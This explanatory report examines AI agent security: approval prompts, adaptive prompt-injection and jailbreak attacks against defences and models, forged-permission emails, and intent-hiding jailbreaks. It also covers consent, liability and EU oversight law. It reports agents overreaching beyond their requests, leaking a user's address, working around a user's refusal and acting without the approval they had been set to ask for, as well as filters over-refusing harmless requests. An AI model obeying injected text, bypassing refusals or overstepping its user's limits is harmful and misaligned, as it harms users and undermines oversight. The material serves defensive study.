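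People may have chosen "ask" because the categories were broad. A "never" rule for spending would have stopped the lounge pass, but also the airport ride that the user wanted. This doesn't explain the rules on private information, where every action in the simulated day was overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing the user wanted. 23 of 35 people still chose "ask" for that category, though they couldn't have known in advance which actions would come up.

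The name "automated review" is slightly misleading, because the model never blocked anything. It flagged all seven overreaching actions for the participants, who approved 46% of them. If it had blocked every action it classed as uncertain, it would have prevented all the overreach but also stopped three actions the user needed, including the airport ride.

Yan's trial is about overreach rather than attacks, because the assistant itself chose the extra actions and the prompts described them truthfully. Most were the kind of thing a helpful assistant might suggest, and a participant who approved $12 of travel insurance may have wanted it. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. These approvals count as failures only because the actions went beyond the original request, so the 40% to 67% approval rates don't show how often people were fooled. An attacker would try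 to make a harmful action look equally helpful, but the trial doesn't measure how often that would work.

The study was also a simulation that took about 11 minutes, with no real money or messages. Recruitment for the standing-rules group continued after random assignment had ended, to bring its numbers up. This probably didn't create the result, because the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among the people recruited before then, though only 16 of them had standing rules.

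### What would settle the matter

No published study has measured how often people stop a rare attack on their own files, money or messages. The experiments either give people nothing to lose or make attacks far more common than they are in real life. People probably stop fewer attacks when they have nothing to lose and more when attacks are common.

A field trial could avoid both. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether the user catches them. Volunteers would agree to this in advance without knowing when it would happen, and the software would keep approved tests from doing harm, as in Anthropic's study. If a programmer sees 100 approval prompts on a working day and one in 2,000 is a test, he would see a test about once a month, and 1,000 such volunteers would produce about 3,000 results in three months. Tests would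 probably still be more frequent than real attacks are for most people, but much closer to the real rate than one request in two.

The trial should assign people at random to approval prompts, an automated reviewer or both, so that careful users don't all end up in one group. It should record how many harmless actions each arrangement blocks, since a user who refuses everything would stop every attack. It should also test both openly dangerous commands and misleading advice like that in HAT-Lab, because a user may be good at refusing one but not the other. Ideally, an outside body would run the trial, because the companies that have the users also have an interest in defending their products.

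A trial could also vary how many prompts each user sees. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) models human reviewers who tire, and finds that sending them more actions to check can make the outcome worse. This result comes from a model rather than a study of people. If it holds for real users, someone who sees three prompts a week may judge them far better than Anthropic's testers did. The 0.6 percentage points that the testers added to the reviewer's catch rate would then be a poor guide to what that person could add.

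## Does trained resistance hold against attackers who adapt?

The people in these experiments missed many attacks, so users depend heavily on the model to resist them. Developers' scores suggest that it usually does, but many of those scores come from attacks chosen in advance. A real attacker who fails can change the wording and try again. An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned against the particular defence it faces.

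### Why a low score on fixed attacks can mislead

The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes both kinds of test on one model, Beam, which Reflection released for anyone to download in November 2026. In the fixed test, Reflection planted the same message in emails and other content that Beam read while working as an agent. The message was written as if it came from the user, and it asked Beam to do the attacker's task first. Beam obeyed in 3.1% of 949 trials on one set of simulated tasks and 3.6% of 560 on another. Adding a short developer instruction to treat such content as data reduced the rates to 0.3% and zero.

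Reflection hired Gray Swan to run the adaptive test. Gray Swan's automated attacker made up to 200 attempts at each scenario, exploring different approaches. Few of its injection attempts worked, but in most scenarios it found at least one that did. It had learned to write injections by attacking Claude models, so an attacker trained on Beam might have done better.

An attack with a low success rate per attempt can have a much higher success rate over many attempts, because a persistent attacker needs only one to work. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In the July benchmark that Schneier on Security reproduces, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. The formula gives 1 − 0.969^15, or 38%, for 15 attempts, but the measured figure was 20%, probably because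 some scenarios are much harder than others and repeated attempts at a hard one gain little. Testers therefore have to measure the effect of persistence directly.

A model can also have a low attack success rate because it is bad at completing tasks. Nemotron 3 Ultra obeyed the attacker in only 4.6% of trials on Reflection's second set of tasks, but it completed just 22% of those tasks when there was no attack. Reflection warns that the model's low rates are partly due to a failure to act at all.

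An average success rate can also hide a weak spot. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports injection attacks on five models that write compliance documents. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, with an average attack success rate of 10.7%. Attempts to override its instructions never worked, and three other kinds of attack worked 1%, 2% and 5% of the time, so at least one other kind must have worked far more often to produce that average. For GPT-4o, an older model, overrides succeeded 30% of the time and attempts to falsify the document succeeded every time, a weakness that a test made up mostly of overrides would have missed.

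### Twelve defences that failed

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

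The researchers needed only existing kinds of attack. Their automated methods all repeatedly proposed candidate attacks, observed how the defended system responded, and used the results to propose better ones. In one version, a language model rewrote the most promising attempts. In another, a model learned from its successes through reinforcement learning. The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 people. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work.

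| Kind of defence | Example | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Safety training | Meta SecAlign, a successor to SecAlign | 96% |
| A filter that screens text | PIGuard, the most resistant of the four filters tested | 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON, which runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 95% |

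Meta SecAlign had reported that a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the same simulated tasks. StruQ, the structured-input training described earlier, failed in every case the researchers tried. The attacks mostly worked by imitating the developer's instructions, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models infer a text's source partly from its style.

On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the humans because it sets many people against one program, but it is still a reason to be careful with scores that come only from automated attackers, including OpenAI's GPT-Red.

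Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker large computing resources, and in some tests the attacker could see how confident a filter was. Someone who attacks Nadia by email gets no such feedback and may never learn whether the attack worked. The study therefore tested whether a strong attacker can break a defence, not how often ordinary attackers will.

The study also didn't test the safety training in the newest commercial models. The researchers blame the failures on training with a fixed collection of attacks. They point out that in image recognition, training produced meaningful robustness only when it kept generating new attacks as the model learned, and then only against the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI's self-play also generates new attacks as the model learns. So the study is strong evidence against one way of training and testing models, but weaker evidence against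 training in general.

All four filters failed too, so automated reviewers need the same scrutiny. None of the 12 defences was a system like CaMeL or FIDES, which use ordinary code to enforce the limits.

The researchers conclude that no experiment can prove a defence robust, and that a good test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### Public contests

Contests let many attackers adapt at once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000. Gray Swan ran the contest with several AI companies and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. NIST, which houses the US institute, calls such contests a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack.

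An attack normally counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails. The compromised agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary, so the user sees a tidy report, as Nadia did.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. Successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of options. But participants could reuse a method that had worked, so this doesn't mean they kept having new ideas.

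Attacks that had worked against Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while those that had worked against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never succeeded against Opus 4.5. A fixed test built from attacks on weak models will therefore overstate a strong model's resistance. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, which suggests that different developers' models share some weaknesses.

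The contest favoured attackers, who could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning turned off, which may have made them easier to fool. The models are about a year old, and Gray Swan has held further rounds since, most recently in August 2026.

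Defenders have done better in some newer challenges. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which all 6,000 attempts failed. He thinks the labs' training has made prompt injection much harder, but he still wouldn't deploy a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed.

Persistence matters for jailbreaks as well. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested commercial models with single messages and with longer conversations, and the models ranked differently in the two tests. In Gray Swan's test of Beam, the attacker got past its refusals in fewer than half of the biological and chemical weapons scenarios, but in most of those on cyberattacks, influence operations and general harm. Trained refusals can evidently hold up better on some subjects than on others, even against the same attacker.

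### The Trajectory Labs test

The most impressive result for trained resistance comes from the July 2026 test mentioned earlier, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. The company ran 72 indirect injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, ten times each, on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A successful attack would have led to harm such as stolen data, fraud or phishing.

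| Model | Mode | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | None of 720 |
| Anthropic's latest models | No approval prompts or reviewer | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex with automated review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The 0.09% success rate is the most informative figure on safety training, because no reviewer was involved. If it covers 720 runs on each of the three Claude models, about two attacks succeeded in 2,160 runs. Auto mode could then have prevented only about two attacks, and nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves. The reviewer mattered much more for GPT-5.6 Sol, where it cut successful attacks by more than two thirds.

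However, Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, and then used them unchanged, so this wasn't an adaptive test of any of these models. That also makes the comparison between companies hard to interpret. Attacks tuned on one Claude model might work better on its successors than on OpenAI's models, but Anthropic may also have fixed the weaknesses they exploited, while OpenAI had no particular reason to prepare for these attacks.

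The test also left out the protections both companies build into their browser extensions, so a complete product might do better. OpenAI released a new version of its automated reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, and both companies have since replaced the models.

### How much 720 failures can rule out

When none of *n* independent trials succeeds, the true success rate *p* could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a run of failures that long would have only a 5% chance:

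(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For *n* = 720, *p* is about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are not independent trials, because they use the same attack on the same task, and an attack that fails once will probably fail again. It is safer to count scenarios. With *n* = 72, the bound on the share of vulnerable scenarios is about 4%.

Even that figure applies only to scenarios where ten runs would have revealed a weakness. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 60% chance (0.95^10) of failing all ten. Both bounds also hold only if the test is a fair sample of future attacks, which it isn't.

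Less than three weeks after Anthropic announced its result, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that got Opus 5 in auto mode to run harmful code during what looked like routine work. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that one version worked in three of five runs, and two variants of another worked in three of five and four of five. Willison (2026), who wrote that he "would love to believe" Anthropic had solved the problem, says auto mode sometimes made things worse by blocking the agent when it tried to stop the harmful code.

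Rehberger notes that these samples are small. With three successes in five runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But even 15% is far above the 0.4% that the earlier test might seem to guarantee. The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs measured how well a collection of older attacks performed, while Rehberger looked for one that would work. His counts show how reliable that attack is once found, but they don't measure how much effort it took to find.

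ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you* reports that the AI Now Institute also got Claude Code in auto mode and Codex in its equivalent to run malicious code while the agents were checking other people's software for security flaws. The institute's tests included Sonnet 5, one of the three models with a perfect score in the Trajectory Labs test.

### Injections that look like ordinary messages

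Developers can train the next model on Rehberger's attack and on the attacks that replace it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that this process has a limit, because some injections can't be distinguished from legitimate messages by their text alone.

In one example, an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden text and gives the model no orders. The assistant should process the refund only if the approval is real, which the email can't prove. An assistant will pay fraudsters if it believes such claims and turn down honest employees if it ignores them.

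They prove this by comparing two situations, one in which the department head approved the refund and one in which an attacker invented the approval. If the assistant has the same information in both, it must pay with the same probability *p* in both. It therefore pays the attacker with probability *p* and refuses the honest employee with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Training can change *p*, but that lowers one error rate only by raising the other.

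The proof is correct, but as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say, it doesn't establish that every application will face such a pair of situations, and a trustworthy check would tell the two apart. In the refund case, a record of approvals would be enough. They also predict that such cases will become more common as agents get more autonomy, but the proof can't show this.

Their main experiment tested an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had asked it only to read or summarise mail. A second copy of the model played the attacker and wrote emails falsely suggesting that the assistant already had permission to reply. After each failure it revised the email, up to 15 times in each of three separate series. Fixed emails got the assistant to reply in 0.67% of 150 scenarios, and the adaptive attack did so in 96.7%. The best emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 (63.3%) and Gemini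 3 Pro (92.6%).

This result is a strong example of what a fixed test can miss, but weaker evidence that the problem can't be solved. Many of the successful emails contained forged evidence that the user had given permission. But the user's real instructions reach the assistant by a different route, so the model had the information it needed to reject the forgery and failed to use it. The researchers had also told the assistant to send appropriate replies without asking the user first, which ruled out the simplest check.

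Another of their experiments suggests that clearer instructions can remove much of the ambiguity. In each of 100 email threads, a colleague asked for one thing the user had authorised and another that required writing to an outsider without authorisation. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models.

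Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that training against injections can damage a model's judgement. When the user hadn't authorised any replies, an ordinary Llama model replied to 54% of emails that claimed permission, and a version with SecAlign training replied to 88%. The two versions also replied to 50% and 85% of similar emails that made no such claim, so the false claim added only three or four percentage points. SecAlign seems to have made the model worse at respecting the user's limits in general, which is a real drawback of the training but not mainly a weakness that attackers can exploit.

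### Checking what the text can't prove

Schneier takes it as known that nobody can prevent prompt injection "in the general case". One of his readers objected that a new kind of model might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. That would be a big improvement, but it wouldn't solve the refund case, because identifying exactly who sent an email doesn't show whether the email is true.

The best reply to the impossibility argument is that it also applies to human secretaries and anyone else who has to act on a message. Secretaries check doubtful claims, and an AI assistant can do the same by looking up a record, verifying the sender or asking the user. Nadia, for example, knows whether she told a supplier that MailBrief could reply for her.

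If no check is available, the developer can still choose the less harmful error. Suppose a share *q* of similar-looking messages are attacks, obeying an attack does harm *H*, and acting on a genuine message brings benefit *B*. Acting is worthwhile on average only if (1 − *q*) × *B* is greater than *q* × *H*. If one message in 100 is an attack, acting makes sense when the harm is less than 99 times the benefit, which may be true of confirming a meeting but is very unlikely to be true of sending someone a passport scan.

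Nadia's request for a summary has no such ambiguity, because nothing a printing firm could write would make it right to send the firm her passport. A model can in principle learn to refuse that every time. The argument is stronger when a user says "deal with my email", because the right action then often depends on what other people claim in their messages.

### Jailbreaks that hide their purpose

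A homeowner and a burglar can use the same words to ask how thieves choose which houses to enter. A model that sees only the question has to treat them alike, so the proof about refunds also applies here. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) claim in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* that attackers can exploit this.

Researchers first asked language models to filter requests by rating how likely each was to be harmful. Jailbreaks with obvious signs of an attack rarely got through, but one method that produced ordinary-looking questions passed the filters 75% of the time on average. The researchers then built a system that automatically surrounds a harmful request with plausible detail. In several tests on 11 models, it succeeded more than 95% of the time.

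The experiments don't establish the claim in the title. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown why the attack works. Their prompts looked normal, but they also included instructions on how the model should respond. Nobody checked whether people could tell the requests from innocent ones. A filter given information about the method let fewer of the requests through, so the text must have contained some clues, but the researchers didn't measure how many innocent requests that filter would block. The models tested, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, are well behind current ones.

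The success rate may also be too high. A model judged the answers and counted one as unsafe if it contained information that somebody could plausibly misuse, even if the information was wrong or impractical. In the researchers' survey about everyday requests with an unclear purpose, people disagreed about whether a model should answer, and many wanted helpful answers to some of these requests despite the risk. Some of the successful jailbreaks the judge counted might therefore be answers that users want.

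Reflection measured the trade-off in tests of Beam, which refused or redirected 94.7% of clearly harmful requests and answered 87.7% of clearly harmless ones. Beam did worse on both in the grey area, where it failed to refuse 16.6% of the harmful requests and failed to answer 29.2% of the harmless ones. Some of these errors were avoidable, because people had been able to label the requests. They had largely asked whether the content would be harmful, which doesn't require knowing what the user intends.

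A developer can base its policy on how much harm an answer could do. If an answer is too dangerous to give to anyone, the model should refuse it however innocent the request appears, so an attacker gains nothing by hiding the purpose. If the answer does little harm, the model can give it to everyone. The hard cases are answers that many people need and a few would use to do serious damage. In these cases, the provider would need outside evidence, such as proof that the user works in a laboratory, because the user may be the attacker.

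### Tests that could decide the question

A convincing test of trained resistance would let both human and automated attackers adapt their methods to the model being tested, with a stated limit on attempts. Running every scenario with and without the product's other safeguards would show how much of the resistance comes from training and how much from an automated reviewer. Testers would need about 300 distinct scenarios with no successful attacks to lower the 95% upper bound on the share of vulnerable scenarios from 4% to 1%.

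The most useful result would be a curve showing how many scenarios attackers break as they make more attempts. If the curve stays near zero for each new model however long they try, training is holding. If it keeps climbing, training only makes attacks take more effort. That can be enough to protect a user like Nadia from an opportunist, but not someone whose data an attacker would spend months trying to get. In November 2026, Reflection and other developers were sponsoring a three-week Gray Swan contest to attack agents as companies deploy them. That comes closer to measuring this than a test with borrowed attacks does.

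The impossibility argument needs a different kind of study. Researchers could sample real tasks that people give to agents and count how often the right action depends on a claim that neither the user's instructions nor any available check can confirm. If such cases are rare, an agent could ask the user about each one without causing much approval fatigue. If they are common, better training won't make it safe to let an agent handle those tasks alone.

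## Who should decide what an assistant may do, and at what cost?

Even if a detector caught every injected instruction, MailBrief would still receive requests that involve no attack. For example, Nadia asks it to book a trip, and the travel agency replies that it needs her passport details. Both the agency and its request are genuine. Whether MailBrief should send the details depends on what Nadia wants, which it can't learn from the email.

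This kind of mistake can do harm even without an attacker. Michael and Roesner cite a Guardian story from September 2026 about Meta's AI agent, which gave out a user's home address without his permission and so sent a buyer to his house. Other sellers routinely give buyers their address and would be annoyed if an agent refused to.

### One request, different answers

A company could write one rule for all its users. The earlier rule, which lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines, would stop Nadia's booking. A looser rule that included travel agencies would let the agent send the details of people who would rather give them over the phone.

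In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much people differ over what data an assistant may share. They asked 205 US adults to train an imaginary personal assistant on a website. Each person answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share certain data with certain tools. In one group of questions, the assistant needed travel documents from the user's cloud storage, such as passport scans and visa records, and in another, data for a music app.

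| Answer | Travel documents | Music app |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always share | 17.8% | 68.3% |
| Share, but ask next time | 56.3% | 30.2% |
| Don't share, but ask next time | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Never share | 16.4% | 0.0% |

If the assistant always shared travel documents, it would go against 26% of these answers, and if it never shared them, it would go against 74%. Asking each time matches about two thirds of the answers. But for the music app, asking matches less than a third, and the extra prompts would make the user less attentive when the assistant asks about the passport.

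Among people who had named travel as an area where they worried about privacy, 20% of answers to travel questions were "always share", compared with 36% among all respondents. People also disagreed far more about some kinds of data than others. For a yes-or-no choice, the standard deviation is highest when answers are evenly split, at 0.5. It was 0.498 for account credentials and 0.485 for passport documents, but only 0.125 for music listening history. A company could probably satisfy nearly everyone with one default for music, but not for passports.

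Participants in the study did not hand over real passports, so their answers may differ from what they would actually do. The researchers also asked about privacy at the start to make participants think about it, which may have made them more cautious than usual.

Some answers also reflected mistakes. The researchers had included data that the task didn't require, and when participants wrongly believed it was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. Someone who sends a passport number for a domestic flight because they think the airline needs it hasn't expressed a preference for sharing passport numbers. An assistant that respects the user's wishes must therefore also tell the user what the task requires.

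### Predicting the user's decision

If users need different rules but tire of being asked for permission, the software could try to predict their answers. Wu and colleagues built a system that does this in two steps. First, a program finds people who made similar decisions in the past and predicts that the user will agree with them. A language model then uses the program's more confident predictions, along with the user's earlier decisions, age, education, gender and attitudes to AI and privacy, to predict whether the user would share the data.

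The system was right 85.1% of the time, but a program that always answered "share" would have been right 69% of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test were decisions to share. Without any of the user's earlier decisions, the system's accuracy was 66.9%, slightly worse than always answering "share". With decisions from one to four earlier tasks, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

Wrongly sharing data is worse than wrongly withholding it, because the user can usually supply a missing passport number later but can't take back one that has been shared. The system shared 15.2% of the data that users had refused to share, or about 350 items in the test. It could avoid many of these errors by acting only when it was confident. It was then right 94.4% of the time, but it made a prediction for only about a quarter of the requests and left the rest to the user.

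The test also left out all "ask next time" answers, which made up more than half of the total. People gave these answers when they thought the decision might depend on the circumstances, and such cases are probably harder to predict. Accuracy also varied between users in ways the average doesn't show. The system predicted every decision correctly for 12.7% of users, but it did no better than chance for one person who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others.

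A deployed system would have to learn from real approvals, which may be worse evidence of users' preferences than answers in a study. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals can reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline. One of the practitioners they interviewed reported often approving requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. A system that treated those approvals as preferences would keep applying them after the user was no longer in a hurry.

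### Intent and reversibility

The software practitioners in the same study, published in October 2026, rarely judged a permission by its type alone; they also considered whether the action fitted the task they intended. In the survey, 67% said they were less likely to approve a request that didn't match the task. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the interviewee didn't want.

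This is a problem for any system of rules about files, tools or recipients. A rule can allow MailBrief to send attachments to the travel agency, but it can't specify that Nadia meant this trip and not the next one. Claude Code's automated reviewer tries to judge intent, but its misses show that it can misjudge what the user agreed to.

Refusals can be ambiguous too. Another interviewee denied several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued with a different method. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusal. Salerno and colleagues want tools to let people specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. For example, "don't read my passwords file" leaves the agent free to look for the password elsewhere, while "don't do anything that needs my password" does not.

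Practitioners also cared about whether they could undo an action. Of those surveyed, 98% were more willing to let an agent read than to grant other permissions. Although 69% were less willing to let it delete files, only 23% said they would never allow it. An interviewee who was wary of deletions relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes. The researchers suggest that an approval prompt should state whether and how the user can reverse an action, and should give a stronger warning if it is irreversible.

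That would help more with deleted files than with leaked data, because even a read-only agent may leak what it has read. The practitioners seem to have understood this, since 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data and 59% ruled out email and other personal information. More than half would therefore never use an assistant like MailBrief. The participants were volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and online forums, so the exact percentages may not hold for programmers in general and are even less likely to hold for other people.

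### Counting the costs on both sides

A successful attack does obvious harm, but even when there is no attack, a defence may delay the user, block something harmless or make the answers worse. A test that contains only attacks will miss these problems.

Approval prompts can take up a lot of users' time. Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's actions is an attack (nobody knows the real figure). In Hossain and colleagues' study, people took about 16 seconds to answer the simplest prompt. At that speed, a user who had to approve every action would spend about 44 hours on prompts for each attack. If they stopped only 13.6% of attacks, as Anthropic's paid testers did, they would spend nearly 330 hours for each attack they stopped. If the assistant asked only before sending an identity document, perhaps ten times a year, the user would spend less than three minutes a year on prompts.

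Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, propose a way to put both costs into one score. Their threat model, called D-SEC, treats attackers and ordinary users as separate groups. It also looks at whole sessions instead of single messages, to allow for adaptive attacks. The developer chooses the defence with the highest value of

*V* = (1 − λ) × *Q* + λ × *R*

*Q* measures security as the share of attackers who never succeed during their session. *R* measures usability as the share of ordinary users who complete their session without the defence blocking a request. The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and a developer who cares more about usability picks a higher value.

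The researchers applied this to three defences for a chatbot that had to keep a password secret: a filter that looks for certain words, a second model that checks the conversation, and a long list of protective instructions in the system prompt. A developer could block a message if any of the three flags it, or only if all three do. The table gives the results for single messages.

| The chatbot blocks a message if | *Q* | *R* | *V* at λ = 0.25 | *V* at λ = 0.5 | *V* at λ = 0.75 |
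| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any defence objects | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| All three object | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

At λ = 0.25, for example, the strict version scores 0.75 × 0.87 + 0.25 × 0.62 = 0.81. The lenient version scores higher once λ is above about 0.66. When the researchers tried every way of combining the three defences, the best one scored 0.79 at λ = 0.5 and 0.85 at λ = 0.75.

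These values of *Q* and *R* come from difficult cases. The researchers removed attacks that a one-line instruction could stop, and for the harmless messages they wrote 60 requests designed to look suspicious. Their other results show that the score depends heavily on which harmless messages are used.

### What 279,000 attacks showed about ordinary users

The attacks came from Gandalf, an online game run by the security company Lakera, in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal its password. In October and November 2024, about 15,000 players sent 279,675 prompts to chatbots with different defences, built on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. Because players had to enter the password to advance, the researchers could tell which attacks had succeeded without guessing from the wording.

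All players of the game are attackers, so Pfister and colleagues used two other sets of messages to represent ordinary users: 1,000 varied requests from a public collection and the 60 suspicious-looking ones. With GPT-4 and all three defences together, the chatbot wrongly blocked 1.9% of the varied requests and 26.3% of the suspicious-looking ones. The word filter caused much of this because it blocked any message that contained "password" or "secret", including a request for good ways to protect a password.

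A developer who tested the chatbot only on the varied requests would conclude that the defences have almost no downside, but people whose jobs involve asking about security would disagree.

Counting blocked messages leaves out some of the burden on users. With the long protective instructions, GPT-4's typical answer to a harmless request was about 15% shorter, and its content also changed. This is only a rough sign of lower quality, because a shorter answer isn't always worse. But a user whose answers had become slightly less useful would get no message explaining why, and couldn't ask for an exception.

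Pfister and colleagues also tested a rule that ends a session after several blocked messages. With all three defences in place and a limit of three blocked messages, the rule stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past every defence. How often it would wrongly end a session again depends on the user. If each message had the same independent chance of a false alarm, someone who sent ten ordinary requests to the GPT-4 version would lose access in about one in 1,300 sessions, while someone who sent ten of the suspicious-looking ones would lose access in about half.

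The researchers found that giving a chatbot a narrow job, such as summarising text, made it harder to attack, and this defence may take less away from users. Players solved fewer levels against a narrow chatbot than against one that would talk about anything. With GPT-4, the average fell from 1.73 levels to 1.28. A narrow tool does less, but someone who only wants summaries loses nothing, which is another argument against letting MailBrief send and delete email.

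The results don't show which kind of defence is best, because they come from old models and a game about a single password, and because the researchers put more work into some defences than others. The formula counts every successful attack as equally bad, although a leaked passport does more damage than a silly answer. It also doesn't count an approval prompt as a block if the user answers it, so the time spent answering would need a separate term.

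D-SEC also doesn't settle who should choose λ. Pfister and colleagues give the choice to the developer, but there is a good case for letting users adjust it when the risk falls on them. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode already gives users a crude form of this control by letting them give up some features for more security. Users shouldn't control λ when the risk falls on others. Michael and Roesner give the example of a customer-service agent, where the company has to restrict what users can do because one might try to use the agent against someone else.

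### Who bears the loss after "allow"

Suppose MailBrief asks Nadia before it sends her passport scan to the travel agency, and she clicks "allow". A month later, someone uses the scan to take out a loan in her name. She made the final decision, so the company behind MailBrief may argue that she should bear the loss.

The terms from Anthropic and OpenAI described earlier point in that direction, and OpenAI has also relied on its terms in the lawsuits over self-harm. Writing such terms costs a company less than fixing a weakness.

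The case against making Nadia bear the loss is that she controlled only the last step. The company decided what the prompt would show, how many others she had already answered that day and which button was easiest to press. It may also know that people miss most dangerous requests, as Anthropic found in its own test. A warning that the company expects users to overlook does little to protect them, but it gives the company a defence afterwards. If one click ends the company's responsibility, it also has less reason to make the next prompt clearer.

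The reply is that adults are entitled to take risks with their own affairs. Nadia may know that the agency is small and its security is poor, and decide that the trip is worth it. If the company had to pay for every approved action that went wrong, it would have good reason to forbid the risky ones, and she would lose a choice she values. She also gets the benefit when things go well. Treating her click as meaningless would also be disrespectful, because it assumes she can't understand what she is agreeing to.

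Both arguments have force, but they apply to different clicks. Consent can cover only what the user had a fair chance to understand and refuse:

- If the prompt showed the real address and the attachment, and the agency later lost the scan, Nadia accepted the risk of dealing with that agency. Her complaint is against the agency.
- If the prompt named "your travel agency" but an injection had replaced its address with a criminal's, she agreed to a different action from the one MailBrief took. The company should bear that loss, because its software described the action wrongly.
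- If the prompt was accurate but was the sixtieth that day, the answer is less clear. She could have read it, but the company chose to ask sixty times. There is a reasonable case for splitting the loss, with more of it going to the company if it could easily have asked less often.
- If she had set MailBrief to ask and it sent the scan without asking, she didn't consent at all. Michael and Roesner saw Claude create an email draft in this way, and they warn that such products can give users only "the appearance of control".

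If the scan had belonged to one of Nadia's clients, her click couldn't have accepted the risk for them.

Telling these cases apart after a loss requires a record of what the prompt displayed, what the user chose and what the assistant then did. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 58% of practitioners wanted lasting records or audit logs. The model must not be able to alter this record, and the user would need a copy, because otherwise the company might hold the only evidence in a dispute about its own product.

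### The duty of human oversight in EU law

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's page on the rule, *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output and override it, and must be aware that they may rely on it too much. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, two competent people must verify critical decisions, with some exceptions for police and border control.

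The Act also places duties on deployers, its term for organisations that use high-risk systems. The text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* requires them to assign the oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". This is far more demanding than showing a dialog to whoever is at the keyboard.

Most personal assistants fall outside these rules. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives examples of high-risk uses such as sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and assisting in surgery. Summarising email and booking trips aren't among them. If Nadia's studio used an agent to rank job applicants, however, the agent would probably count as high-risk. The duty could then matter in a case like the one Li and colleagues describe, where a CV contains a hidden note.

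A person who uses AI for purely private purposes has no duties as a deployer under the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the 2026 amendments keep this exemption. Private users therefore don't have to organise formal oversight of their own assistants, but the exemption doesn't assign that oversight to anyone else.

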